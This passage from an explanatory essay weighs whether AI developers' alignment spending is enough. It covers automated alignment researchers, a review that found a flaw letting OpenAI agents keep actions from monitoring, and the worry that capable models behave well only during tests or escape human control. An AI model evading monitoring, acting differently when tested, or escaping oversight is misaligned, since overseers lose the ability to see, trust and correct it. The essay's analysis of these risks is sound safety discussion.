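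The paper's title limits its claim to "well-characterized" failures, meaning those someone already knows how to measure. The version on Anthropic's blog omits that qualifier from its title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. An agent can't improve a score for a fault that nobody has thought to test for. Chen and colleagues cited an argument by Aleksandr Bowkis and others that automated researchers could be dangerous on questions where people judge the answers poorly, because the researchers' errors would go unnoticed. Goertzel's old worry also applies, since a model with slightly mistaken values might train its successor according to them.

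### What is spent and what would be enough

The share of its effort that a company puts into alignment doesn't show how much the task needs. A company might put in 2% because 2% is enough, or because it has neglected the problem and been lucky so far. To tell which, you have to look at what happens when it puts in more, and at whether the resulting system meets a reasonable standard.

In the automated experiments, a few days and about a thousand dollars' worth of AI time produced large improvements in small models. This suggests that at least some alignment work is cheap, which fits the view that fixing known faults is a small task. It also shows that low spending had left some of this easy work undone.

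A company that holds back a model has admitted that its efforts so far were not enough by its own standard. OpenAI did this with GPT-6.1 Astra, despite paying for the monitoring and the pauses. But releasing a model doesn't show that a company's efforts were enough, because it may have missed a fault. The Straits Times reported that a pilot review earlier in 2026 by METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found a weakness that OpenAI's agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI later told the reviewers that it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

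There is also no agreed standard for "enough". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be "safety cases", the detailed arguments from evidence that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability and makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

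### Are the current methods working?

Amodei is among those who think careful work with methods like today's can succeed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thought the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He wanted development to slow down, but he also wrote that he believed it was possible to build AI safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

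The experiments give this view some support. Researchers can now repeatedly measure a fault, reduce it without an obvious loss of ability, and check that the fix works on a larger model. This was impossible when Goertzel and Yudkowsky argued about machines that nobody had built. If each generation of AI can help to align the next, the human work might remain manageable even as the models become harder to understand.

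The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. He objects that Amodei asserts, without argument, that good practice and moderate caution will also be enough for superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's best practice "woefully inadequate" for that. MIRI goes further and now wants an international halt.

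They disagree about whether success with present models is evidence about much more powerful ones. A fix that also works on a model 4.7 times as large is some evidence that it is. But both models are too weak to resist correction, and a more capable one might behave well only during tests. Chen and colleagues therefore rejected methods that made their larger models more aware of being tested, though this guards only against the forms of awareness they could detect.

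InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, argued that even a completely aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which companies could raise as they became more confident in their safety techniques. OpenAI has also found that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable, so the 20% overhead it reported in August may not be enough for later models.
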